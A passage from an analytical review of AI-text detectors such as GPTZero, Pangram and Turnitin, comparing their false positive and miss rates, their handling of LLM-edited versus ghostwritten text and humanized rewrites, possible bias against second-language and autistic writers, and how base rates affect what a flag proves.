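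| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged, 2020–2022 | Applicants with a flagged essay, 2020–2022 | Applicants with a flagged essay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% | 56.1% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% | 75.6% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% | 45.9% |
| Pangram "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% | 63.0% |

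The rate per applicant is higher than the rate per essay because each applicant submits at least five essays, any of which can be falsely flagged. If each essay independently had a 2.8% chance of an "AI" or "Mixed" verdict from Pangram, 13% of applicants with five essays (1 − 0.972⁵) would receive at least one. The actual figure for 2022 was 11.9%. An admissions office that adopted the loosest rule would wrongly suspect about one honest applicant in ten, even though Pangram almost never labels a human essay "AI".

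Pangram's rate for that rule rose from 7.2% of applicants in 2021 to 11.9% in 2022, a larger rise than chance would explain. Isley and colleagues assume that applicants made negligible use of LLMs before ChatGPT. If a few had already used earlier writing programs built on GPT-3, some of the 2022 flags would be correct, and the actual false positive rate would be lower than the one in the table.

Headers, formatting marks and essay questions left in the files also affected the verdicts. Before the main analysis, the researchers used an LLM to remove this text and compared the versions to check that it had not changed the applicants' own words. The removal changed the labels of 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from "AI" to another verdict. A teacher who uploads an essay with the assignment question still at the top may therefore get a different verdict than for the essay alone.

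The miss rate cannot be calculated from the applications, because nobody knows which of the later essays an LLM wrote. Isley and colleagues argue that few fully AI-written essays escaped detection, based on the low miss rates that Jabarian and Imas reported, but that benchmark contains no application essays and no writing by applicants trying to avoid detection.

Isley and colleagues consider their 56% estimate of AI use among the 2025 applicants conservative, since it leaves out lighter use and anything GPTZero missed. The estimate based on Pangram's "AI" verdict is 46%, though both tools flagged almost nobody before ChatGPT. The ten-point gap could come from Pangram's misses, or from GPTZero's wider "AI" category, which includes human drafts that an LLM rewrote. GPTZero let the researchers use its software for free and one of its employees advised them, but the independent check with Pangram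 found the same steep rise.

### Why the results disagree

The table puts the tests side by side. For the Deep Research papers, a score of at least 50% counts as a flag.

| Tool and version | Test | Text | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin, April 2023 | Weber-Wulff and colleagues | Undergraduate-level texts, ChatGPT | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 untouched, 10 of 18 edited or reworded |
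| GPTZero, March 2023 | Same | Same | 9 of 18 | 1 of 18 untouched, 2 of 18 edited or reworded |
| OpenAI classifier, March 2023 | Same | Same | 0 of 18 | 5 of 18 untouched, 11 of 18 edited or reworded |
| Pangram, 2025 | Jabarian and Imas | Novels, news, reviews, blogs, résumés | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero, 2025 | Same | Same | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai, 2025 | Same | Same | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
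| Turnitin, GPTZero and Copyleaks, published 2026 | *International Journal for Educational Integrity* | Graduate theses, Deep Research papers | 0 of 40 each | 40 of 40 each |
| Pangram, published 2026 | Same | Same | 0 of 40 | At least 1 of 40 |
| Pangram 3.3.2, June 2026 | Epoch AI | Scientific passages | 0 of 165 | 0 of 99 plain, 25 of 99 imitations |
| GPTZero, version of 11 May 2026 | Same | Same | 0 of 165 | 1 of 99 plain, 24 of 99 imitations |
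| Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2, June 2026 | Same | Same | 1 of 165 | 0 of 99 plain, 29 of 99 imitations |
| GPTZero 3.9, published 2026 | Isley and colleagues | Application essays, 2020–2022 | 0.1–0.3% | Unknown |
| Pangram 3.1, published 2026 | Same | Same | 0.0–0.1% | Unknown |

The false positive rates agree fairly well if "Mixed" verdicts are excluded. They also fit the earlier tests on old abstracts, in which Pangram and GPTZero flagged almost none. GPTZero's poor result in 2023 came entirely from its "may include parts" verdict, and counting such partial verdicts as detections raises the number of false positives in the application essays roughly tenfold. A university comparing two products needs to know whether each figure counts these verdicts.

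The miss rates differ mainly because the machine texts differ. Current tools nearly always catch text that a well-known LLM writes from a plain request, but they often miss text from an LLM that imitates a scientist or searches the web to write a long report. Epoch AI's pairs of passages on matching topics show that even text from the same LLM can be easy or hard to detect. Polishing and humanizing programs lower detection further, and how often Pangram missed the rewritten PNAS abstracts also depended heavily on the LLM used.

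Text length may also affect accuracy. *Trusting AI to detect AI*, an evaluation of 13 detectors, found acceptable results on long theses but systematic failures on short coursework. The Deep Research papers show, however, that length alone does not make a text easy to detect.

GPTZero's scores on those papers are hard to explain. The version that Epoch AI tested caught 295 of 297 passages from plain prompts, yet in the other study no fully generated paper scored above 27% and no hybrid above 28%, although at least 32% of each hybrid was AI text. GPTZero may have improved between the two tests, or the recorded number may not have been the share of AI text. GPTZero gives separate probabilities for "AI", "Mixed" and "Human", so a paper that it confidently classifies as mixed gets a low probability for "AI". If the study recorded that probability, GPTZero may have detected more of the machine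 text than its scores suggest. The same explanation can't apply to Turnitin, whose score is by definition the share of sentences that it labels "AI".

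## Can detectors tell editing help from ghostwriting, and do they survive rewriting?

Most universities let students use an LLM for small corrections but forbid them to have it write the essay, as Gehring and Paaßen note in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*. To enforce such a rule, a detector has to flag the ghostwritten essay but not the corrected one. In tests so far, detectors have often flagged both. Some also miss nearly all machine text after it is run through a humanizer, a commercial service that rewrites text so that detectors classify it as human-written.

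### Polished abstracts

Karr and colleagues collected 642 abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each one in three ways, then scored every version with Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero, counting a score of 0.50 or more as a flag. The table shows the share of abstracts flagged.

| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
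|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Polished from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Polished with the article at hand | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| Written new from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

Both detectors flagged more abstracts when Gemini did more of the writing, so their scores give some information about the amount of help, but a single flag gives much less. If a journal received 100 polished and 100 newly written abstracts like the older ones, Pangram would flag about 64 of the polished abstracts and 97 of the newly written ones, so 40% of its flags would be on polished text. The polished abstracts from 2023–2025 probably drew more flags than the older ones partly because some authors had already used an LLM on the originals.

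Karr and colleagues call the first kind of rewrite a light edit, but they asked Gemini to make the abstract sound better and more human-like, with at least some changes. They acknowledge that this is closer to light rewriting than to grammar correction, so the 64% and 38% figures don't apply to a student who only had a chatbot fix the spelling.

### Lighter edits

In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tested 12 detectors on human writing polished by LLMs. They took 300 human texts of six kinds, including paper abstracts, and had five LLMs polish each one at four levels, from "extremely minor" to "major". In a second set, the LLMs had to change a fixed share of the words, from 1% to 75%. This produced 14,713 polished texts. They set each detector's threshold for the highest accuracy on human and fully generated text, and most detectors then wrongly flagged between 1% and 8% of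 the human originals.

After "extremely minor" edits by Llama 2, an older Meta model, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. For most detectors, the share of texts flagged barely changed with the amount of editing. A RoBERTa detector, for example, flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% with major polishing. Of the six kinds of text, detectors flagged paper abstracts least often, at 16% to 31% on average after extremely minor edits, and speeches most often.

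The requested degree of polishing is a poor guide to how much an LLM changed. Saha and Feizi discarded polished texts whose meaning had drifted too far from the original. Of the 1,200 versions expected from each LLM across the four degrees, 1,152 by GPT-4o remained but only 744 by Llama 2. Llama 2 evidently often rewrote far more than the prompt asked for, which may explain part of the high flag rates on its texts. Saha and Feizi suggest instead that newer LLMs write more like people. The versions of the commercial detectors they tested also predate the products' current labels for edited text.

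Gehring and Paaßen built a corpus called GEDE to test detectors against different university rules. They started from 916 human essays, cut to about 300 words, and had GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 produce more than 12,500 others at graded levels of help:

- The LLM corrects the grammar and language of a student's essay.
- The LLM rewrites the student's essay freely.
- The LLM writes the essay from a summary of the student's points, with or without the assignment question.
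- The LLM writes the essay from the question alone.
- A second program rewrites an essay that an LLM wrote, to hide its origin.

The table shows how many forbidden essays four free detectors caught under two rules, with the threshold set so that they flagged 5% of permitted essays.

| Detector | Rule forbids all LLM help | Rule allows correcting and rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on essays | 90.6% | 38.8% |
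| Fast-DetectGPT | 73.5% | 55.4% |
| DetectGPT | 61.5% | 32.3% |
| Ghostbuster | 57.4% | 22.3% |

Under the second rule, many permitted essays score high, so the threshold has to rise until only 5% of them exceed it, and a large share of the ghostwritten essays then fall below it too. RoBERTa separated essays that an LLM wrote from the question alone from unaided ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. Against essays that an LLM had rewritten, its AUC was 0.71. But Gehring and Paaßen had trained it only on unaided and fully generated essays, with no separate label for edited ones. They recommend training on all the levels.

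### Scoring the degree of editing

Companies have moved in that direction. EditLens, the detector by Thai and colleagues, most of whom work for Pangram, gives a text a score from 0 to 1 for how heavily an LLM edited it. They built it in four steps:

1. Three LLMs edited human texts from before 2022, following 303 different instructions, such as "Make this more descriptive".
2. A program turned each original and its edited version into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured the angle between them. If the original were (1, 0) and the edited version (0.8, 0.6), the cosine of the angle would be 0.8 and the distance 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
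3. That distance became the edited text's target score. Untouched human texts got 0 and fully generated texts got 1.
4. They trained an LLM to predict the target from the edited text alone, because a teacher does not have the earlier draft.

Three people who regularly read AI text compared pairs of edited versions and judged which one the LLM had changed more, and their choices mostly matched this distance. But a detector that never sees the draft can at best estimate the average amount of editing behind similar texts, so two students who hand in the same paragraph after very different amounts of help get the same score.

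In the developers' own test, EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for an earlier Pangram model. The gap was widest on edited text, where EditLens had an F1 of 0.87 and the other two had 0.51 and 0.43. On text from an LLM that was not in the training data, its macro-F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.85. The training texts were reviews, stories, news and educational web pages, and included no set of student essays or research papers.

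Pangram put the method into its product in December 2025. Version 3.0 has four labels: "fully human-written", "lightly AI-assisted" (grammar fixes, new phrasing and translation), "moderately AI-assisted" (added detail and rewriting in another style) and "fully AI-generated". The company reports that it labels 0.14% of human essays lightly assisted and 0.0064% fully AI-generated, and it calls the exact line between the categories "more of an art than a science". At launch, free accounts showed lightly assisted text as human and moderately assisted text as AI-generated, so a teacher without a subscription could not tell moderate assistance from full generation.

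Pangram 3.2 seems to have rated most of the polished abstracts it flagged as largely machine-written, although every claim in them came from a person. In one of Pangram's worked examples, a paragraph that ChatGPT had cleaned up scored 0.52 and was labelled "lightly edited". Karr and colleagues would have counted that score as a flag, but few of the flagged abstracts can have scored that low. The 306 older polished abstracts averaged 0.669, and those below 0.50 can have contributed at most 0.09 of that, so the flagged ones averaged at least 0.90. In the worked examples, 0.89 was already "fully AI". This comparison is rough because Pangram adjusted its scale in later versions.

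### Outside tests of the edit scores

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested two smaller public versions of EditLens. Their texts include arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia articles and stories, some edited by three open LLMs and some written from scratch by eight. They also trained a simple classifier on 14 countable features of style. The table gives the AUCs.

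| Comparison | EditLens, RoBERTa version | EditLens, Llama version | Classifier with 14 style features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human against AI-edited | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| AI-edited against AI-generated | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Both EditLens versions are good at detecting LLM use in a text but weaker at telling editing from ghostwriting, the distinction most university rules depend on. The style classifier has the opposite strengths. LLMs writing from scratch used a more varied vocabulary than people, while LLMs editing a person's text barely changed its variety of vocabulary and mainly lowered the share of content words. Averaging the style classifier's score with that of the Llama version gave AUCs of 0.94 and 0.99. The comparison favours the style classifier because Shan and colleagues trained it on texts from the same corpus.

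One version of *MixDetect* tracked the requested degree of editing in Saha and Feizi's polished texts more closely than EditLens did, though its rank correlation of 0.58 is moderate. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports a trial of Pangram 4.1 on an article that openly includes passages by ChatGPT. The tool rated the article 93% human and put some of the ChatGPT passages in segments it labelled human with high confidence. In another trial, unchanged sentences moved to a different category when the text around them changed. These few trials can't establish an error rate, but they are a reason not to treat the label on a single sentence as proof of who wrote it.

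### Judging the ideas separately from the wording

An LLM's wording in an essay does not show who came up with the argument. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) therefore asked LLMs both who had the ideas in each text and who wrote the prose. Their 860 test documents include student essays, academic writing, news and fiction.

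Claude Fable 5.2 did best. It attributed the ideas to a person in 99.3% of the texts in which an LLM had only written or polished the prose, and to an AI in 89.2% of the fully AI-generated texts. IdeaLens, a detector trained for this task, scored 93.4% and 83.8% respectively.

This is far better than the free detectors' results on the GEDE essays, although the two tests used different texts and measures. However, when Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a text must predate LLMs because of a date in it, its accuracy in judging the prose of AI-rewritten texts fell from 80% to 35%. Most of the LLMs were also much worse at recognising stories that people had written in their own words from a machine's ideas. Fable 5.2 recognised 98% of these stories, but the other five leading commercial models recognised between 30% and 80%.

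Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram 4.1 on AI-edited text, because their benchmarks and Pangram define it differently. The benchmarks count any text that has passed through an LLM as AI prose, including the most lightly edited texts, where a median of 2% of the words changed, while Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of change. One of the researchers works for Pangram.

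*Beyond the Final Actor* makes a similar distinction with a trained detector. The detector judges who created the content by how the text's arguments connect, and who edited it by the style of short units of text. It beat 12 other detectors at sorting texts into the paper's four classes, with few false alarms.

### Humanized and paraphrased text

Karr and colleagues also ran every abstract through one commercial humanizer and rescored it. The table pools Gemini's three versions of each abstract.

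| Detector and period | Flagged before the humanizer | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, 2013–15 | 80.6% | 1.5% |
| GPTZero, 2013–15 | 55.8% | 4.0% |
| Pangram, 2023–25 | 86.5% | 3.4% |
| GPTZero, 2023–25 | 61.6% | 3.9% |

GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model used as a third judge, still flagged 70% of the humanized versions of the older abstracts. But it also flagged 47% of the untouched originals from those years, so its verdicts are of little use.

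Other tests of rewriting gave mixed results. The 14 tools that Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested in 2023 missed far more ChatGPT texts after a paraphrasing program had reworded them. In GEDE, a paraphrasing program had little effect, and the RoBERTa detector still caught more than 99% of the rewritten essays. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's miss rates stayed low against a humanizer, but their test did not include academic text. Commercial humanizers have to keep up with detectors, so a result for one service, detector version and kind of text may not hold for another. Human revision also lowers detector scores. When experts edited LLM output, the EditLens score fell in 89% of the documents, by 0.33 on average across the whole set.

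Pangram has released new versions since Karr and colleagues tested version 3.2. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 3.3 catches more humanized text than 3.2. According to The Decoder's report on Pangram 4, the company says that it withstands humanizers and can tell lightly polished text from fully generated text. Both claims rest on the company's own tests. In Epoch AI's test, an LLM also got past Pangram about a quarter of the time when it imitated a particular scientist.

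### Does honest editing carry more risk than evasion?

Karr and colleagues conclude that an author who honestly polishes a text runs a higher risk of punishment than one who has an LLM write it and then humanizes it. Their figures support this up to a point, since Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the polished abstracts and at most 4% of the humanized rewrites. They warn that the two rates do not belong in the same error table. The first counts polished abstracts as human work and the second counts the same abstracts as machine work, so the comparison is about policy and does not measure accuracy.

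The gap comes more from the humanizer than from whether the author was honest. Before humanizing, both detectors flagged ghostwritten abstracts far more often than polished ones, and after it they flagged only about 3% of the polished ones. The risk to honest authors who don't use a humanizer, relative to ghostwriters, therefore depends on how many ghostwriters do. On the older abstracts, Pangram flagged 97.4% of the newly written versions and about 1.5% of rewrites after humanizing. If a third of ghostwriters used the humanizer, Pangram would flag ⅔ × 97.4% + ⅓ × 1.5% = 65% of ghostwritten abstracts, almost the same as the 64% for polished ones. Honest authors would be at greater risk only if more than about a third of ghostwriters used it. For GPTZero, the threshold is 58%. The real share was not measured in these studies.

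The experiment also doesn't test the kind of cheating the paper opens with, in which a student has an LLM write a paper with no original analysis. Every abstract reports a researcher's own work, including those that Gemini wrote from the article. The results show that detectors respond to wording regardless of who did the research, but not how they treat an essay whose argument came from an LLM.

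No one checked whether the humanized abstracts kept the meaning of the originals. They were 27% longer on average (229 words versus 180), so the humanizer did more than swap words. A reviewer who knows the paper may catch an abstract that misreports its findings even if it passes a detector, so the share that passed the detectors is an upper limit on successful evasion.

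## Whose human writing gets flagged?

Flagging text that a person wrote unaided is plainly an error, whereas an author who had an LLM polish their abstract did at least use one. A small 2023 experiment suggested that these errors mainly affect people writing in a second language. Later studies support this for some detectors and contradict it for others.

### Seven detectors and 91 TOEFL essays

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven widely used detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one.

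Liang and colleagues attributed the flags to low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict the text. People writing in a second language tend to use fewer different words and simpler grammar, which makes their text more predictable. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. To test the explanation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to change the vocabulary of both sets of essays and ran the detectors again.

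| Essays | ChatGPT's task | Average share flagged before | Average share flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 TOEFL essays | Make the words sound more like a native speaker's | 61.2% | 11.8% |
| 88 American essays | Simplify the words, as if a non-native speaker had written them | 5.2% | 56.7% |

Predictable vocabulary explains both results, because after ChatGPT's rewriting, perplexity rose in the TOEFL essays and fell in the American ones. The second row alone would be weak evidence for this, since the detectors might have flagged the American essays because ChatGPT had rewritten them. But ChatGPT had also rewritten the TOEFL essays, and flags on those fell. Most of the TOEFL essays passed only after an LLM had worked on them, and Liang and colleagues point out that second-language writers might have to use AI to avoid being falsely accused of using it.

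A gap between 61% and 5% is too wide to be chance, even with fewer than 100 essays in each group. The comparison is flawed, though, because the two groups differed in age, in the questions they answered and probably in the kinds of mistakes they made, as well as in their first language. Young pupils' spelling mistakes make a text harder to predict, which may be why the American essays were flagged less often. Liang and colleagues call their work a pilot study and note that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2.

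They also studied the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline came before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, meaning their wording was more predictable (p = 0.035). This result does not show how many of the abstracts a detector would flag. Country is also a rough guide to a person's first language. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, object to another study's use of American affiliations to infer first language, since many authors at American institutions grew up or trained elsewhere. Misclassifying authors in this way usually makes a measured gap smaller, so the real one may be larger.

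Other experiments found similar gaps. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity* (2026), a systematic review focused on medical students, reports that the median false positive rate across six studies was 55.7% for non-native student writers and 3.2% for native ones. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation. This conclusion treats every flag as an accusation, and a median over several tools is a poor guide to any one of them.

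### Detectors trained on second-language essays

ETS has essays by native and non-native speakers who answered the same questions in the same test, so using them avoids the main weakness of the 2023 comparison. Jiang and colleagues (2024) used such essays for their GRE classifiers, and Jiang says on ETS's website that the team compared the results for the two groups. According to Zu and colleagues, the best classifier showed no evidence of bias.

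That classifier also used perplexity measured with GPT-2, so the measure cannot be the whole problem. A classifier trained on thousands of candidates' essays can learn that many people write predictably and weigh perplexity against other features, such as grammatical errors. However, the evidence covers one test and comes from the organisation that runs it. A lecturer has no comparable set of human essays for each assignment.

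Hao, also of ETS, cites this work in arguing against a ban on detectors, which Hao compares to banning cars because of accidents. Hao argues that the 2023 finding came from a small dataset and that carefully developed detectors need not be biased, but also warns that error rates may differ for second-language writers and people with unusual writing styles. Buyers cannot easily tell whether a company has developed its detector carefully, because companies publish only part of their training data.

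Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts below its 300-word minimum, according to Chambers and Kelley (2026) in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. This fits Hao's warning that accuracy drops sharply on short texts. However, Turnitin ran the test itself, and the lack of a significant difference on longer texts does not prove that the rates are equal.

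An outside test of a current tool, GPTZero, supports the replies. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that its false positive rate differed for international applicants or for those who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS, another English test. The comparison rests on few cases because false flags were rare before ChatGPT, but their rarity also limits how large a gap the comparison could have missed. In the worst year before ChatGPT, 1.4% of applicants had an essay that GPTZero confidently labelled "AI". About half of the applicants came from institutions outside the United States, so even if every false flag had fallen on them, their rate would have been about 2.8%, far below the 61% in the TOEFL experiment.

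### Is second-language writing always more predictable?

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) found in *Different Time, Different Language* that texts by non-native speakers of Czech did not have lower perplexity than texts by native speakers. They also tested detectors from three families and found no systematic bias against the non-native writers. They report that current detectors work well without relying on perplexity.

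A small vocabulary probably makes a learner's text easier to predict, while mistakes and odd phrases make it harder. Which effect is stronger may depend on the language, the writer's level and the task. Czech words take many different endings, so learners have many chances to make mistakes, which might explain the result. *Who Writes What* (2025), a study of how authors' traits affect detection, suggests that mistakes could cause false flags if a detector was trained only on native writing, and that advanced learners may write polished prose that resembles an LLM's.

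### The same manuscript before and after an editor

Two groups of writers always differ in more than the trait being compared, so Park and colleagues compared each document with an edited version of itself. They obtained 135,389 texts that non-native English speakers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company, between 2018 and 2025, along with the versions that its native-speaking editors returned. Each pair has the same author and content, and only the wording differs. Company rules allow editors to use AI to catch mechanical errors such as missing punctuation, but not to rewrite. The median edit added and deleted characters equal to 17.5% of the original.

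Academic manuscripts make up 53% of the orders in the collection, and admissions texts such as application essays make up 38%. Park and colleagues ran 13 public detectors on every pair and treated any flag on the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022 as a false positive.

| Detector | Main signal | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank, log-likelihood, entropy and GLTR | Raw token statistics | 99.8–100% | 99.9–100% |
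| RoBERTa | Training on GPT-2 text | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Training against a paraphraser | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Probability compared with expected probability | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Local changes in token probabilities | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | Training on many LLMs | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | Forward and backward predictions | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| DiVeye | Variation in predictability | 0.4% | 0.6% |
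| DetectLLM-LRR | Likelihood and token rank | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | Two models' predictions | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The false positive rates on the same human texts range from 0% to 100%, but much of that range comes from how Park and colleagues set the cut-offs. They converted each detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For the log-likelihood detector, a score of 0.5 corresponds to an average log-probability of −5 per token, which with natural logarithms is a perplexity of e⁵, or about 148. Almost all ordinary English prose has a lower perplexity than that, so the detector flags nearly all of it, whoever wrote it.

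The cut-off for Fast-DetectGPT is a score of zero, which is where human passages cluster, so it is bound to flag many of them.

The 0% for Binoculars is doubtful for the opposite reason. Its developers flag a text when its ratio falls below 0.901, but Park and colleagues used a formula that gives higher AI scores to higher ratios and flags a text only when the ratio exceeds 1. The originals' average score of 0.384 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.905, just above the developers' cutoff. Unless Park and colleagues computed the ratio differently, the developers' rule might have flagged a large share of these manuscripts, so the near-zero rate is weak evidence that Binoculars is safe for second-language writers.

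The paper also reports inconsistent false positive rates for the same originals. RADAR's is 88.3% in one table and 75.8% in another, while MAGE's is 16.7% in the first and 21.9% in the second.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the rates depend on the cut-off and consider the changes after editing more reliable. If 1,000 authors had their manuscripts edited, Fast-DetectGPT would flag about 64 more of them afterwards and MAGE about 91 fewer. One likely reason for the increase is that editors remove mistakes and awkward phrases, which makes the text more predictable and raises probability-based scores like Fast-DetectGPT's. MAGE was trained on labelled examples and may have learned to associate something in the unedited prose with machines.

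Heavier editing usually produced a larger shift. MAGE's score fell by 0.03 on average in the fifth of documents with the lightest editing and by 0.21 in the fifth with the heaviest. But the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in how far any detector's score moved. With more than 100,000 pairs, even trivial shifts are statistically significant, and only seven of the 13 detectors shifted enough to matter by conventional standards.

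The experiment shows that human polishing can change a detector's verdict on human work. It does not show that detectors treat non-native authors worse than native ones, because the collection contains no unedited manuscripts by native speakers. The collection also contains no LLM-written text, so the experiment cannot show whether a detector that clears the manuscripts would catch it. Park and colleagues tested no commercial detector. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, which has an interest in the argument that a flag may reflect an editor's work instead of AI use.

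### Differences between disciplines

Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested two online tools, GPTZero and ZeroGPT, and DetectGPT on three kinds of research abstract: those written by humans, those generated by ChatGPT o1 or Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental, and those written by humans and then edited by one of these LLMs for readability. Pratama found that the tools' failings disproportionately affected non-native speakers and certain disciplines. A higher flag rate for one group is harder to interpret for the LLM-edited abstracts, because flagging them is not a false positive in the same sense as flagging unaided human text.

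Among the original 2023–2025 abstracts that Karr and colleagues collected, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology, though some of these abstracts may contain AI text. Neither tool flagged any of the 2013–2015 abstracts, but each field had only 70 to 84 of them, so the true false positive rate in one field could still be as high as about 4%.

Detectors may catch machine text better in some fields than in others, which could explain part of this gap. When Gemini polished the recent abstracts using the same instructions in every field, Pangram flagged 92.4% of the theology abstracts and 73.7% of the chemistry ones. Detection rates were also higher outside the natural sciences in earlier tests of GPTZero on abstracts written by ChatGPT and of Pangram on rewritten PNAS abstracts. Theologians would therefore get more flags than chemists even if both used LLMs equally often.

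Vocabulary may be one cause of false flags. Karr and colleagues found that detector scores rose with the share of words that had ten or more letters and the share that were on a standard list of academic vocabulary, and fell with the share of numbers and symbols. The rank correlations were modest, about 0.3 for both long words and academic words. They were calculated on original and rewritten abstracts pooled together, so they do not show that long words cause false flags on unaided writing.

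### Autistic writers

Concern about autistic writers comes mostly from individual cases, such as a professor accused of using AI to write emails, who attributed the accusation to being autistic. Clinical descriptions of autistic language use words such as "formal" and "repetitive", which people also apply to LLM prose. Chambers and Kelley tested the idea by running OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text on 59,947 Reddit posts, comparing posts from 13 forums for autistic people with posts from 12 general forums that have a similar style.

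The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Posts in the autism forums were shorter, and short posts are flagged more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on the first 300 words of 33,216 longer posts. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%. After they adjusted for other features of the text, the odds of a flag were 50% higher for posts from the autism forums, or about five more flags per 1,000 posts.

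Chambers and Kelley's study is weak evidence about autistic students. They inferred autism from the forum a person posted in. Some posts date from after ChatGPT's release, so a few of the flagged ones may be machine-generated. Forum posts also read very differently from essays, and the detector is seven years old. Perplexity was about the same in both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference in how often they were flagged. Chambers and Kelley suspect that the true gap is larger, because each group contains some people who belong in the other. But the groups also wrote about different topics, which could bias the result in either direction.

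The RoBERTa detector that flagged 93% of the manuscripts in the editing study is a version of the OpenAI program that flagged under 2% of the Reddit posts. In the test by Gao and colleagues, a version of it gave medical abstracts from leading journals a median "fake" score of 0.02%. Differences in genre may explain some of this gap, but the labels may also have been reversed. The program gives separate probabilities for "Fake" and "Real", and reading the wrong one would turn a false positive rate of 7% into 93%. Testing the detector on known machine texts would have exposed such a mistake.

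Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers said so twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Teachers can make such accusations without a detector, so the survey is not evidence that detectors flag Black students' writing more often.

### Which detectors does the bias finding apply to?

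The evidence of bias against second-language writers is strongest for the early 2023 tools, most of which relied on GPT-2, and for any detector that flags text just for having low perplexity. Free detectors of this kind are still easy to download, and they are likely to flag many essays that English learners wrote themselves. The evidence does not extend to ETS's classifiers, which were trained on essays by real test candidates.

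Of the current commercial products, GPTZero has been tested most directly, and the test found no difference in "AI" verdicts between international and domestic applicants. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 old PNAS abstracts, so any gap between groups of authors on such text must be tiny. Both results are for fairly long, finished prose. "Mixed" verdicts leave more room for unequal treatment, because up to about one in ten applicants before ChatGPT wrongly received one. For Turnitin, the main evidence on language background comes from the company itself.

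A detector may flag second-language writers more often than native speakers even if it flags the two groups' unaided writing at the same rate. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of the international applicants in Isley and colleagues' study, compared with 38.6% of domestic ones. It showed no such gap on essays written before ChatGPT, so the international applicants probably used LLMs more. Some may have written the content themselves and used an LLM only to improve their English, which the "AI" label also covers.

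## How much does one flag prove, and what can thousands of flags show?

The probability that an LLM wrote a flagged essay depends on the detector's false positive rate, its detection rate and the base rate, which is the share of all submitted essays that an LLM wrote. The false positive rate alone is not enough, because it describes only essays that people wrote.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, an LLM wrote 100 of the essays, and a detector catches 85 of those. If the detector's false positive rate is 5%, it also flags 45 of the 900 honest essays, so 85 of its 130 flags (65%) are right. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 9 honest essays, and 85 of its 94 flags (90%) are right. At 0.02%, Pangram's rate on old PNAS abstracts, it would flag about one honest essay in 5,000, so almost every flag would be right.

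If an LLM wrote only 1% of the essays, a flag from the same detector is much weaker evidence. The table uses 10,000 essays so that the counts are whole numbers.

| False positive rate | Honest essays flagged, base rate 10% | Flags that are right | Honest essays flagged, base rate 1% | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 850 of 1,300 (65%) | 495 | 85 of 580 (15%) |
| 1% | 90 | 850 of 940 (90%) | 99 | 85 of 184 (46%) |
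| 0.02% | 2 | 850 of 852 (99.8%) | 2 | 85 of 87 (98%) |

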